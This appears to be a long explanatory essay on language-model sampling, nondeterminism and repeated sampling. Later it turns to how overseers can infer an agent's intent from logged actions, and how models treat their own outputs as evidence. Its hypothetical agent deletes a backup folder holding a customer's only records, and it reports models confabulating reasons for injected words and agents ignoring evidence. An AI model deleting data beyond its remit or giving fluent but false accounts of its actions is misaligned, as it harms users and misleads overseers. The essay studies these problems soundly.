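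Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. With $k$ = 2 and a temperature of 1, A gets 0.881, B gets 0.119, and C can't appear.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. With $p$ = 0.9, A falls short at 0.844, so the program adds B and stops at 0.958. With $p$ = 0.8, it keeps only A, which amounts to greedy decoding. The number of tokens kept also depends on the distribution. At a temperature of 2, A and B total only 0.860, so top-p at 0.9 keeps all three tokens, while top-k still keeps two.

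These rules exist because very unlikely tokens can derail a text. In *p-less Sampling*, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) propose a rule with no setting to choose. It keeps every token whose probability is at least the sum of all the squared probabilities. In the toy case at a temperature of 1, that sum is 0.73, so the rule keeps only A. They justify the rule by treating the distribution as the model's degree of belief about which token is correct, which is doubtful when "Paris" and "It's" can both begin a correct reply. The rule can work without that interpretation, and in their tests on maths and reasoning it kept accuracy high over a wide range of temperatures.

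### The likeliest token, string and answer

Greedy decoding picks the likeliest token at each step, but this need not produce the likeliest string. Suppose someone asks where a composer was born, and the model can give four replies (treating each name as one token):

| First token | Second token | Whole string |
|---|---|---|
| In (0.64) | Vienna (0.40) | 0.256 |
| In (0.64) | Pressburg (0.30) | 0.192 |
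| In (0.64) | Bratislava (0.30) | 0.192 |
| Budapest (0.36) | full stop (1.00) | 0.360 |

Greedy decoding picks "In" and then "Vienna", but the most likely single string is "Budapest.", with a probability of 0.360. The most likely answer is Bratislava, with a total probability of 0.384, because Pressburg is an old name for the same city and the probabilities for both names are added together.

Lowering the temperature doesn't raise the probability of the most likely string either. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Budapest" falls from 0.36 to 0.24, because the program shifts probability toward the most likely first token without accounting for how that token's probability is then split among different strings. Squaring the probabilities of the four whole strings and rescaling them would instead raise "Budapest" to 0.48.

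Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the two procedures differ in general and built a sampler that approximates the whole-string version. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, regenerates the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version largely according to how probable the old and new strings are. With base models, the sampler nearly matched the accuracy of reward training on maths problems and beat it on a set of coding problems. The base models' probabilities for whole solutions therefore contained information about correctness that ordinary sampling did not use. The sampler wouldn't help in the composer example, though, because sharpening whole strings there favors Budapest over the likelier answer.

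### Unusual tokens in long outputs

Even if unusual tokens are rare at each step, a long output will almost certainly contain some. Suppose they have 1% of the probability at every step. If the draws are independent, the chance that a 1,000-token output contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

or 99.996%. The average output contains ten.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. If half of all outputs had a 2% chance of an unusual token at each step and the other half had none, the average would still be 1%, but only about half of the outputs would contain one. Top-p sampling with $p$ set to 0.99 also removes unusual tokens if they are the least likely ones at each step.

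An unusual token is often harmless because it is a less common way to continue. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 replies to a request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model wrote that he was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and in "New York City" in the other eight. Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Rounding caused the difference here, not a random draw. Many other unusual tokens begin a synonym, an aside or a sentence with a different structure.

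The harm depends on what the token determines. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service agent chooses between looking up an order, passing the case to a person, asking a question and denying the request. The probability of denial is about 0.001 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.019 at 1 and 0.079 at 2, and one such draw could cost a customer a refund. Karan and Du note that a few "pivotal tokens" can also have a large influence on whether written reasoning reaches the right result.

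The 99.996% is therefore not the chance of an error. If one in a hundred unusual tokens caused an error, about 10% of the 1,000-token outputs would contain an error.

### Whether temperature can change a belief

Suppose a model gives "1872" a probability of 60% and "1874" a probability of 40% at a temperature of 1. With the same logits, the probability of sampling "1872" is 55% at a temperature of 2, 69% at 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding.

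Keeling and Street see temperature as a problem for anyone who infers a model's credence from how often it gives an answer. If a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its parameters. Changing the temperature doesn't alter the parameters, so it wouldn't change those credences, but it does change how often each answer appears. The frequencies would then reflect the user's choice of temperature as well as any credence the model has. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), the entropy of models' choices of travel destinations rose with temperature in all six settings tested.

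Keeling and Street also reply that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary, because training corrected the network's predictions at that temperature. They treat top-p the same way, since setting $p$ to 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged. But these settings only remove a distortion, and Keeling and Street still see no positive reason to expect the frequencies to track credences.

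A base model's probabilities fit its training text at a temperature of 1, because developers compute the cross-entropy loss at that temperature. The right temperature is harder to identify for post-trained models, because they go through several kinds of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that went through fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own practice answers at a temperature that developers also choose.

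Training methods don't all sample at a temperature of 1. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that only a temperature of 1 draws answers from the model's own distribution, and compares it with 1.2 and 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls 0.7 a common temperature for reinforcement learning. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), the model learns to set the temperature, which varies between prompts and even between positions in one answer, so there is no single training temperature. Some evidence supports 1 as the natural value. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), where one model learns from another's probabilities, a temperature of 1 worked better than the two alternatives tried.

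A bigger difficulty would remain even if every developer used 1, because reward training can build the effect of a lower temperature into the parameters. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) considers training in which the reward for an answer is the model's own logprob for it. Putting $R(y) = \ln \pi_0(y)$ into the earlier formula for the ideal result of reward training gives

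$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\ln \pi_0(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ = 1, this squares the old probabilities and rescales them. If each year is a single token, the trained model writes "1872" 69% of the time at a temperature of 1, exactly as the starting model did at 0.5. Keeling and Street could answer that the credence may have changed along with the parameters. But, as with the coin, the change comes from the developer's choice of $\beta$ and not from new evidence about the composer, so it looks much like the outside influence they wanted to exclude.

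Training on real tasks may not be equivalent to any change of temperature. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) argues that task rewards do more than sharpen what the base model already produces. Still, there is no particular reason to expect a post-trained model's probabilities at temperature 1 to match how often it is correct. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired their post-trained model's calibration by setting the temperature to 2.5, which divides the logits by 2.5. The training temperature is a good convention for comparing models, but a post-trained model's probabilities at that temperature shouldn't be taken as its beliefs.

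### Different outputs at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the same prompt can still produce different texts because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines explain that an identical batch would give identical results, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests. The 1,000 replies about Feynman, which Qwen3-235B generated at temperature zero, included 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then split between "Queens" and "New York City". With software that always adds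 in the same order, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Rounding only changes the chosen token when two candidates are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same text both alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, and in every case the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, so one token was at most about 5% more likely than the other. None changed with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise but need more memory and computation. These rare changes add up over a whole answer, and on grade-school maths 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions. Training the model to leave wider gaps between its top two tokens reduced this to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3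 to 2.9 points.

The reported probabilities also vary between runs. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated each run 50 times and found noticeable variation in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, but very little near 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax, in which a small change $\delta$ in a token's logit changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, that is 0.025 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.99. A probability from a single run is therefore least exact when it is near 0.5.

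### What repeated sampling measures

The text from a single greedy run shows the most probable token at each step, but not whether its probability was 51% or 99%. Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning gives an estimate of each answer's probability under the sampling settings used. If an answer has a true probability of 60%, its share of 100 samples will usually be within 10 percentage points of that.

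Testers need more samples to find rare outputs. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 300 runs. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that tests based on one deterministic output per prompt miss rare but dangerous replies. This criticism applies to relying on greedy decoding, but they direct it at Thinking Machines' work on reproducibility, which seems to be the wrong target. Software that removes rounding differences can still draw tokens at random, so a tester could take 1,000 samples with 1,000 seeds and later reproduce any of them exactly.

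Greedy decoding can also make a model look less capable than it is. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how often four models solved coding, maths and reasoning questions, typically with 1,500 samples at each of 16 or more temperatures. At temperature zero, leaving rounding aside, a model solves a question either every time or never. On many fairly easy questions, the greedy answer was wrong, but the model often succeeded with a little randomness. Someone who repeated the greedy run would see the same wrong answer each time and might conclude that the model couldn't solve the question.

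Random draws don't help much when the wrong answer has most of the probability, as with the composer's death date. The samples all come from the same distribution, so their agreement doesn't confirm the date the way agreement between independent sources would.

Taking more samples and choosing the most common answer can even lower accuracy. Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. The most common answer among 100 samples will then almost always be the wrong one. If each answer can be checked, for example by running a program's tests, ten samples are enough to find the right one 97% of the time. For the composer, the check would need a source outside the samples, such as a parish register.

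## Reading a model's action and reading a person's action

When a model runs as an agent, some of its tokens form commands that a program carries out, so a sampled token can lead to a deleted folder or a sent email. Someone who reads the log afterwards will naturally ask what the agent was trying to do and how sure it was, as they would about a colleague. People often answer these questions about each other from a single action, and psychologists have described fairly exactly how they do it.

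### Inferring a goal from an action

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her destination. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and an observer has to work backwards from the actions to the goal, which is why they call this inverse planning. The formula is Bayes' rule:

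$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The last factor is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The factor before it is how likely someone with that goal is to act this way. To calculate that probability, Baker and colleagues assume that people usually take efficient routes to their goals. They multiply the value of each possible action by a number $\beta$, then apply a softmax to get the actions' probabilities. A person with a high $\beta$ nearly always takes the best route, and detours become more common as $\beta$ falls.

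Suppose someone leaves an office and turns left, towards a café and away from the station. For either destination, the right turn is better than the wrong one by 2 units of value, so a person heading for the café turns left with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$. The probability that the person is going to the café is then:

| $\beta$ | Chance of turning left if going to the café | Café and station equally likely beforehand | Café 20% likely beforehand |
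|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The same left turn can therefore make it anywhere from 29% to 98% likely that the person is going to the café, depending on what the observer expected beforehand and how erratic the observer thinks the person is.

To see whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals. They told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. While a dot was on an efficient route to both A and B, participants rated the two about equally. After the last obstacle, a single step towards A convinced them that A was the goal. In the model that best matched their ratings, the dot had a 25% chance of changing its goal after each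 move, and $\beta$ was 2.

### Noise in human choice

The softmax in this account reflects a long line of research on inconsistent choices. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. People made more mistakes when the two were close. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the chance of choosing an option equals its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. For decisions with payoffs $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, this gives

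$$P(1) = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_1 + \pi_2}$$

With payoffs of 3 and 1, a person takes the better option 75% of the time. But adding 10 to both payoffs lowers this to 54%, even though the better option is still better by 2. Economists often avoid the problem by using exponentials:

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\lambda\pi_1}}{e^{\lambda\pi_1} + e^{\lambda\pi_2}}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how precisely people respond to payoffs. At $\lambda$ = 2, people choose an option whose payoff is lower by 1 about 12% of the time, but one whose payoff is lower by 3 only 0.25% of the time, so larger mistakes are rarer. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended the idea to games where every player chooses this way and expects the others to do the same. They fitted their model to data from a variety of experiments.

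This formula is the same softmax that turns a language model's logits into probabilities, with $\lambda\pi$ in place of the logit. So randomness alone doesn't distinguish a model's choices from a person's. However, the formula describes only how often people choose each option, not why. Apparent noise may be a mistake, or it may come from something the researcher didn't observe, which Goeree and colleagues say is the more common view in economics. A commuter who takes the slower road one day in ten may have a child to drop off. When a sampler picks a token with a probability of 0.1, there is no hidden reason for that particular pick.

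A model's logits also aren't payoffs, so the softmax doesn't by itself make a disastrous command less likely than a harmless one. Training with a reward can do this, but only to the extent that the reward reflects the damage.

### How psychologists measure confidence

Psychologists usually measure confidence separately from the choice itself, by asking for it. In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* (Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman, 2012), participants watched a cloud of moving dots for 0.7 seconds. They then looked towards one of two targets to show whether the dots were moving up or down, and rated their confidence on a scale from pure chance to complete certainty. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right 67% of the time.

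Because the dots moved partly at random, each trial contained small surges of upward and downward motion. The researchers compared these surges with the responses. Choices depended about equally on extra motion in the chosen direction and on a lack of motion in the other. Confidence depended mainly on motion in the chosen direction and hardly at all on motion in the other. Motion measurably affected confidence only up to about 0.26 seconds into the display, compared with 0.73 seconds for choices. A second experiment, in which people judged which of two flickering patches was brighter, gave much the same result.

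Participants were still, on average, more confident when they were right. *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments* notes that confidence usually goes with accuracy in this kind of task, but not always. In *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*, 28 people judged moving dots and rated their confidence a second later. Their ratings predicted how they balanced speed against accuracy in later decisions.

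A person's choice and their confidence in it are separate measurements that depend on the evidence in different ways. The closest equivalent of that confidence in a model is probably the confidence level it outputs when prompted for one. A token probability is a third quantity, which measures how often the model would make the same choice if the situation repeated exactly. Nobody can infer this frequency for a person from a single choice.

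### What one can observe in a model

The action probability is the probability that a model, run as an agent, takes a given action in a given situation. If the action is a short command that the model outputs immediately, researchers can calculate it by adding up the probabilities of all the strings that carry it out, as with an answer class. Otherwise they can estimate it by restoring the situation, running the agent many times and counting how often it takes the action. Neither method is possible with a person, who remembers the first attempt and can't return to their earlier state.

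But a single run of an agent reveals less about how close a decision was than a single human action often does. People tend to take longer over close decisions, and the standard models of perceptual choice, in which evidence builds up to a threshold, account for reaction times as well as errors. A standard language model does the same computation for a token whether the sampler picks an option with a probability of 0.03 or 0.97. The resulting command looks the same in the log and has the same effect at either probability. The text after it usually continues as if the action had been planned (the next section covers how an action affects later output).

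So an observer who sees only the log misses the signs of hesitation that a person might show, while one with access to the model can get much better evidence than anyone can get about a person. Three cases show what each observer could conclude.

### Two equally good first steps

An agent has to repair a program. It can begin by reading the error log or by running the tests, and it gives each a probability of 0.5. From either start, it goes on to repair the program 95% of the time. The entropy of the first step is 0.69, the highest possible for two options, but the chance of success is

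$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.95$$

The agent is no more in doubt about the outcome than a person choosing between two equally fast roads home. Now suppose reading the log leads to success 95% of the time and running the tests only 5%. The first step still has an entropy of 0.69, but the overall chance of success is 50%. To distinguish the two situations, one has to continue the run from each first step and count how often it succeeds.

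### A harmful step at 0.97

Suppose an agent that has to free up disk space finds a folder called "old_backups" and deletes it. The model gave the delete command a probability of 0.97, but the folder held the only copy of a customer's records. The probability doesn't show that the agent had good grounds for the deletion, or that anything in the network represented the harm.

Inverse planning shows why the action alone can't establish the agent's reason for it. Suppose an investigator thinks the agent either treated the folder as redundant or treated the records as valuable and deleted them anyway. If both explanations would lead to deletion 97% of the time, an investigator who gave the second a 10% chance beforehand should still give it 10%.

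A change to the situation could help. The investigator adds a note saying that the folder is the only copy. If the agent had simply been mistaken, the probability of deletion should now fall, say to 0.02. If it was indifferent to the records, the probability should stay at 0.97. One more deletion would then raise the chance of indifference from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.97}{0.1 \times 0.97 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.84$$

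Even this assumes that the agent uses the note. It might delete the folder because "delete old backups" is common in the clean-up scripts it learned from, whatever the note says. Baker and colleagues could reasonably assume that their participants saw the dots as pursuing goals. But a language model's action may be likely just because such text often continues that way, and an investigator who leaves out this explanation will infer intentions too readily.

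### A harmful step at 0.03

Suppose the agent asks the user about the folder 97% of the time and deletes it 3% of the time. In 1,000 runs, it will delete the folder about 30 times. Each of those logs will show that the agent found the folder, issued the right command to delete it and continued. You couldn't tell from any of them that the agent usually asks.

People who see one such log are likely to read too much into it if they assume that agents rarely act at random. Suppose an investigator thinks that 1% of agents have a destructive goal that leads them to delete backups 90% of the time. If the investigator believes that all other agents do so only once in 1,000 runs, a single deletion makes a destructive goal 90% likely. If the true figure for the others is 3%, it is only 23% likely:

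$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.03} \approx 0.23$$

Rerunning the agent from the same point takes little effort and is informative. Two reruns in which the agent asks the user would lower the 23% to about 0.3%.

A deletion with a 3% probability can still do harm. It has a 74% chance of not appearing in ten test runs, and an agent that meets the same situation 100,000 times would delete about 3,000 folders. An agent that deletes backups in 3% of its tasks may do so at random across all tasks, or every time in one kind of task that makes up 3% of the total. Greedy decoding would stop the random deletions but not the others, and only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two.

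### When the model reasons first

Current agents often write out their reasoning before they act. As with the final answer to a maths problem, the command is then nearly certain by the time it comes up. Suppose that the agent with the backups writes one of two lines of reasoning. In 97% of runs, it notes that the folder may hold the only copy, and then deletes it with a probability of just 0.001. In the other 3%, it writes that the folder looks unused, and then deletes it with a probability of 0.999. The overall probability of an action $a$ is an average over the possible reasoning $r$:

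$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

For the deletion, this is

$$0.97 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times 0.999 \approx 0.031$$

Someone who reads the command's logprobs in one of these rare runs will see 99.9% for an action that the agent takes in 3% of runs. The sampler also drew the reasoning before the command, and in another run the agent would probably have chosen a different action with the same near-certainty.

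A person who has thought something through also acts without hesitation, and we don't usually complain that they might have thought differently. The comparison seems fair as a description of how the action follows from the reasoning. But an operator who wants to know whether the agent can be trusted with backups needs the 3%, and the probability of the final command doesn't provide it.

One can find where the agent made its decision by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and letting the agent finish it many times from there. If 3% of the continuations delete the folder when the cut comes just before the sentence containing "unused", and nearly all do when it comes just after, the agent made the decision in that sentence. This takes many runs, but it works even with models that don't return logprobs, as long as the interface lets the user supply the partial reasoning.

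### Log-probabilities of scientific agents

Researchers have measured token probabilities in agents on realistic tasks, but without separating actions from everything else. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific fields. Some tasks mostly required following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out which ions are in a solution. They used three models and analyzed logprobs for one, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

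The average logprob was −0.20 on the procedural tasks and about −0.27 on the hypothesis-driven tasks and chemical synthesis planning. The corresponding typical token probabilities (geometric means) are 0.82 and 0.76. The researchers also started some runs with steps copied from an earlier successful run. On procedural tasks with high token probabilities, such as building a model to predict a material's properties, one or two copied steps raised the success rate above its usual level. On tasks with lower token probabilities, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run.

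Ríos-García and colleagues interpret the lower logprobs as lower confidence. That may be partly right, but the average covers nearly every token in the agent's messages, including its reasoning and its choice of words. Suppose a 500-token message contains a five-token command. If the probability of each command token fell from 0.99 to 0.5, the average logprob would fall by only about 0.007, a tenth of the difference between the two groups of tasks. The probability of the agent's chosen action could therefore fall sharply without visibly changing the average. A chemist's notes may also be harder to predict, word by word, than the steps of a standard simulation.

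Another of their results is a reason not to treat high token probabilities as a sign of careful work. They had a model label the steps in a sample of runs by all three agents, and checked whether the agents used the evidence they gathered. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on procedural tasks, where GPT-OSS had the higher token probabilities, and in 60% on hypothesis-driven ones. Ignoring a result may matter less when the procedure is fixed. But this finding also weakens the test with the note about the only copy, because an agent that deletes the folder after reading the note may have failed to use the note rather than been indifferent to the records.

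### Asking the model whether it meant it

One could ask a person about their action. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's answer to such a question depends on the network's activity before the output. The Anthropic study used Claude models up to Opus 4.1.

The experimenter gave the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked which word came to mind. The experimenter then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, and asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

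The experimenter then repeated the exchange, but added a pattern of internal activity while the model processed the original sentence. The researchers had recorded this pattern when the model was about to talk about bread. The model now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the word, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The researchers tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding patterns at several strengths and network layers, and had another model judge whether each reply disowned the word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in disowned words, and many other models showed a smaller one.

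So the answer depended at least partly on the network's earlier activity, not only on whether "bread" fits the sentence. Lindsey suggests that the network may check how likely the output was given that activity, and so use its earlier prediction as a record of what it intended.

This kind of self-report is unreliable. In a separate test, the researchers told models that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether the models noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. None of the standard models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so the detections were not just guesses. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies to an injection suggested real awareness of it.

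Nobody in these experiments asked a model about an unlikely output it had sampled itself. If the network does compare its outputs with its earlier predictions, it might report that a deletion with a 3% probability and no prior reasoning was unintended. After written reasoning that called the folder unused, the command had a probability of 0.999, so the same check would presumably lead the model to report it as intended. The made-up reasons for "bread" show that a model's explanation of an action can be fluent and wrong.

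### The distribution or the act

There are good arguments for treating either the distribution or the sampled act as the model's choice. Suppose two servers run the same model on the same input with different seeds, and one agent deletes the folder while the other asks the user. The acts differ only because of the seed, since both networks gave the two options the same probabilities. If a choice is supposed to reveal something about the one who makes it, the distribution seems the better candidate. It also predicts what will happen in other runs better than a single act does. The bread experiment gives this view some support, because the model's judgment of what it had intended depended on activity from before the output.

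On the other hand, the records are gone however improbable the action was. Users deal with the whole system, including a sampler whose settings a developer or user chose, so it would be odd to tell the customer that the system had mostly chosen to ask. People's choices are partly random too, and we still call what they did their choice, even if they would have done something else nine times out of ten. It may not matter much that a model's randomness comes from outside the network. A developer could put a random number in the prompt and train the network to act on it without any sampling. Each action would then have a probability of 0 or 1 given its input, but the agent would behave just as randomly.

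The distribution is harder to defend as the model's choice when the model writes out reasoning before it acts. The network computes probabilities for one token at a time, and in the example with reasoning it never computes the 3%, which can be found only by averaging over many runs. A spread-out distribution may also combine several definite ways to continue, as when a base model predicts text that either a careful or a careless administrator might have written. Nothing is settled until the sampler draws a token and the program adds it to the input.

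On balance, "choice" in the sense of a commitment describes the act better than the distribution, which is more like a tendency. Questions about a model's goals or safety are usually about the tendency, and measuring it takes many runs in varied situations. A single act is enough to show what the system did and that it is capable of doing it.

The difference affects how an operator might prevent the deletion. If the agent acts without reasoning and the delete command starts with a 3% token, a sampler that discards unlikely tokens can block it. If the agent writes out its reasoning first, the command has a probability of 0.999 by the time the agent reaches it. The 3% chance of deletion may then come from three earlier tokens with probabilities of about 0.31 each, all likely enough to pass the cut-off. The operator would have to change the model's tendency to delete through training or instructions,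 or require permission for every deletion.

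## How a model treats its own earlier output as evidence

Once the program adds a sampled token to the input, the network processes it just as it would text written by someone else. In training, earlier words were a good guide to later ones, partly because the people who wrote them had information that the network lacked. A sampled token comes from the network itself, so if the model guessed the composer's death year, the "1872" in its reply adds no information about him. It still changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

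### Observing a choice and making one

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to explain the problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model predicts the expert's games well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens box 1, the model gives the prize a probability of 1, which is correct because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

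Now suppose the model plays the game itself. It picks box 1 at random, and the choice becomes part of its input. In every recording, the opened box contained the prize, so the model again assigns a probability of 1 to finding the prize, as it would have if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is 0.5 because the choice was random.

Ortega and colleagues borrow a distinction from the theory of causation. The expert's choice is an observation, since it depends on where the prize is and so provides evidence about it. The model's choice is an intervention, made without that knowledge. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens afterwards, the probabilities of $\theta$ in the two cases are

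$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

where $do(a)$ marks an intervention. The only difference is the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the chance that the expert would take this action if $\theta$ were true. After its own action, a model should leave this factor out and learn only from the result.

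When a model treats its own earlier output as evidence, that output can outweigh real evidence. In a longer test, a model imitates an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model picks machine 3 and treats this as the expert's choice, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others, rise sixfold. If the machine then fails to pay out, the odds should fall to a third of that. The odds are then still double what they were at the start, so the model rates machine 3 more highly after losing on it than before picking it.

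Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating. When the model treated its own picks as observations, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it picked machine 3 in 19 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. When the model treated its picks as interventions, it ended up mostly picking the best machine in all three runs.

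### How a guess raises later probabilities

The same thing can happen inside a single reply. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that the composer died in 1874 (H1) and 0.4 to the hypothesis that he died in 1872 (H2). Call the token "1872" $b$. Writers on the subject are usually right, so $b$ has a probability of 0.1 if H1 is true and 0.9 if H2 is true. The model's probability for $b$ is therefore

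$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.42$$

The sampler happens to draw $b$. If the model treats it as an observation, the probability of H2 becomes

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.42} \approx 0.86$$

That would be correct if a music historian had written "1872". But the model sampled the token from its own distribution, so the probability of H2 should still be 0.4.

Suppose the reply goes on to give the composer's age at death and the number of years by which his wife outlived him. Both depend on the year, and writers again get each right 90% of the time. If the sampler keeps drawing tokens that fit 1872, the probabilities develop like this:

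| Already in the reply | Probability of H2, own tokens as observations | Probability that the next token fits 1872 | Probability of H2, own tokens as interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Year | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Year and age | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The token probabilities rise from 0.42 for the year to 0.79 for the age and 0.89 for the number of years the widow lived alone, although the model has no better information about the later details. High token probabilities late in an answer may show only that those details are consistent with an early guess.

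This updating is reasonable in some respects. A reply should be consistent, and a model that ignored its own "1872" would often go on to give an age that fits 1874. The chain rule also requires each token's probability to depend on the tokens before it. Over many replies, the updates cancel out. H2 rises to 0.86 in the 42% of replies that begin with "1872" and falls to 0.07 in the other 58%, which averages to 0.40. But it is an error to treat the later probabilities in a single reply as evidence about the composer, or to let an agent act on them. Sampling several replies from the start would reveal the uncertainty.

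Ortega and colleagues also note that the effect is small when the model's other input is very informative about the hidden fact. For example, if the user has pasted in a biography that gives the date, the model's own earlier words have little effect on the probabilities it assigns to different dates.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured uncertainty in long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At the first unsupported claim in an answer, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution jumped, then fell by half within one token. The model's disagreement with a larger Qwen3 reference model took three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy was also about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. A detector that relies on the model's own uncertainty will therefore tend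 to flag the first fabrication and miss those that build on it.

### Exposure bias

During pretraining, the model predicts each word from real text. When it predicts the tenth word of a sentence, the first nine are the author's, even if the model would have given some of them very low probabilities. When the model writes a reply, the earlier words of the reply are its own. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. It can make errors build up, because after a mistake the model has to continue a kind of text that it rarely or never saw in training.

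In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu notes that people usually equate exposure bias with the problem that Ortega and colleagues describe, and argues that their description explains more of the cause. One problem can also occur without the other. A better network might handle unfamiliar text well, but no amount of recorded games would fix the prize-and-frog player, because the recordings leave out what the expert knew. Even a perfect predictor of the recordings would assign the prize a probability of 1 after its own random pick.

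Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training. After the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done. The penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, and the game continues from the model's own action. This teaches the model not to treat its own choices as evidence about the hidden fact, but it requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does.

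Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue that the problem can arise without an expert. In their example, a model has to name a research paper's author, guesses "Maxwell", and then writes as if Maxwell were the author. They prove for an idealized setting that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes the problem, and demonstrate this with small models in simple games. They consider the later training of assistants on their own outputs, including training on human feedback, a version of the same remedy. Esanu disagrees, arguing that human feedback reduces exposure bias but doesn't address the confusion between actions and observations.

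I think the answer depends on whether the feedback reflects accuracy. If a program checks the model's answers, a wrong guess followed by a consistent story gets no reward, and the model can learn that its guesses are unreliable. But a person who can't check when the composer died may give the consistent story a high reward.

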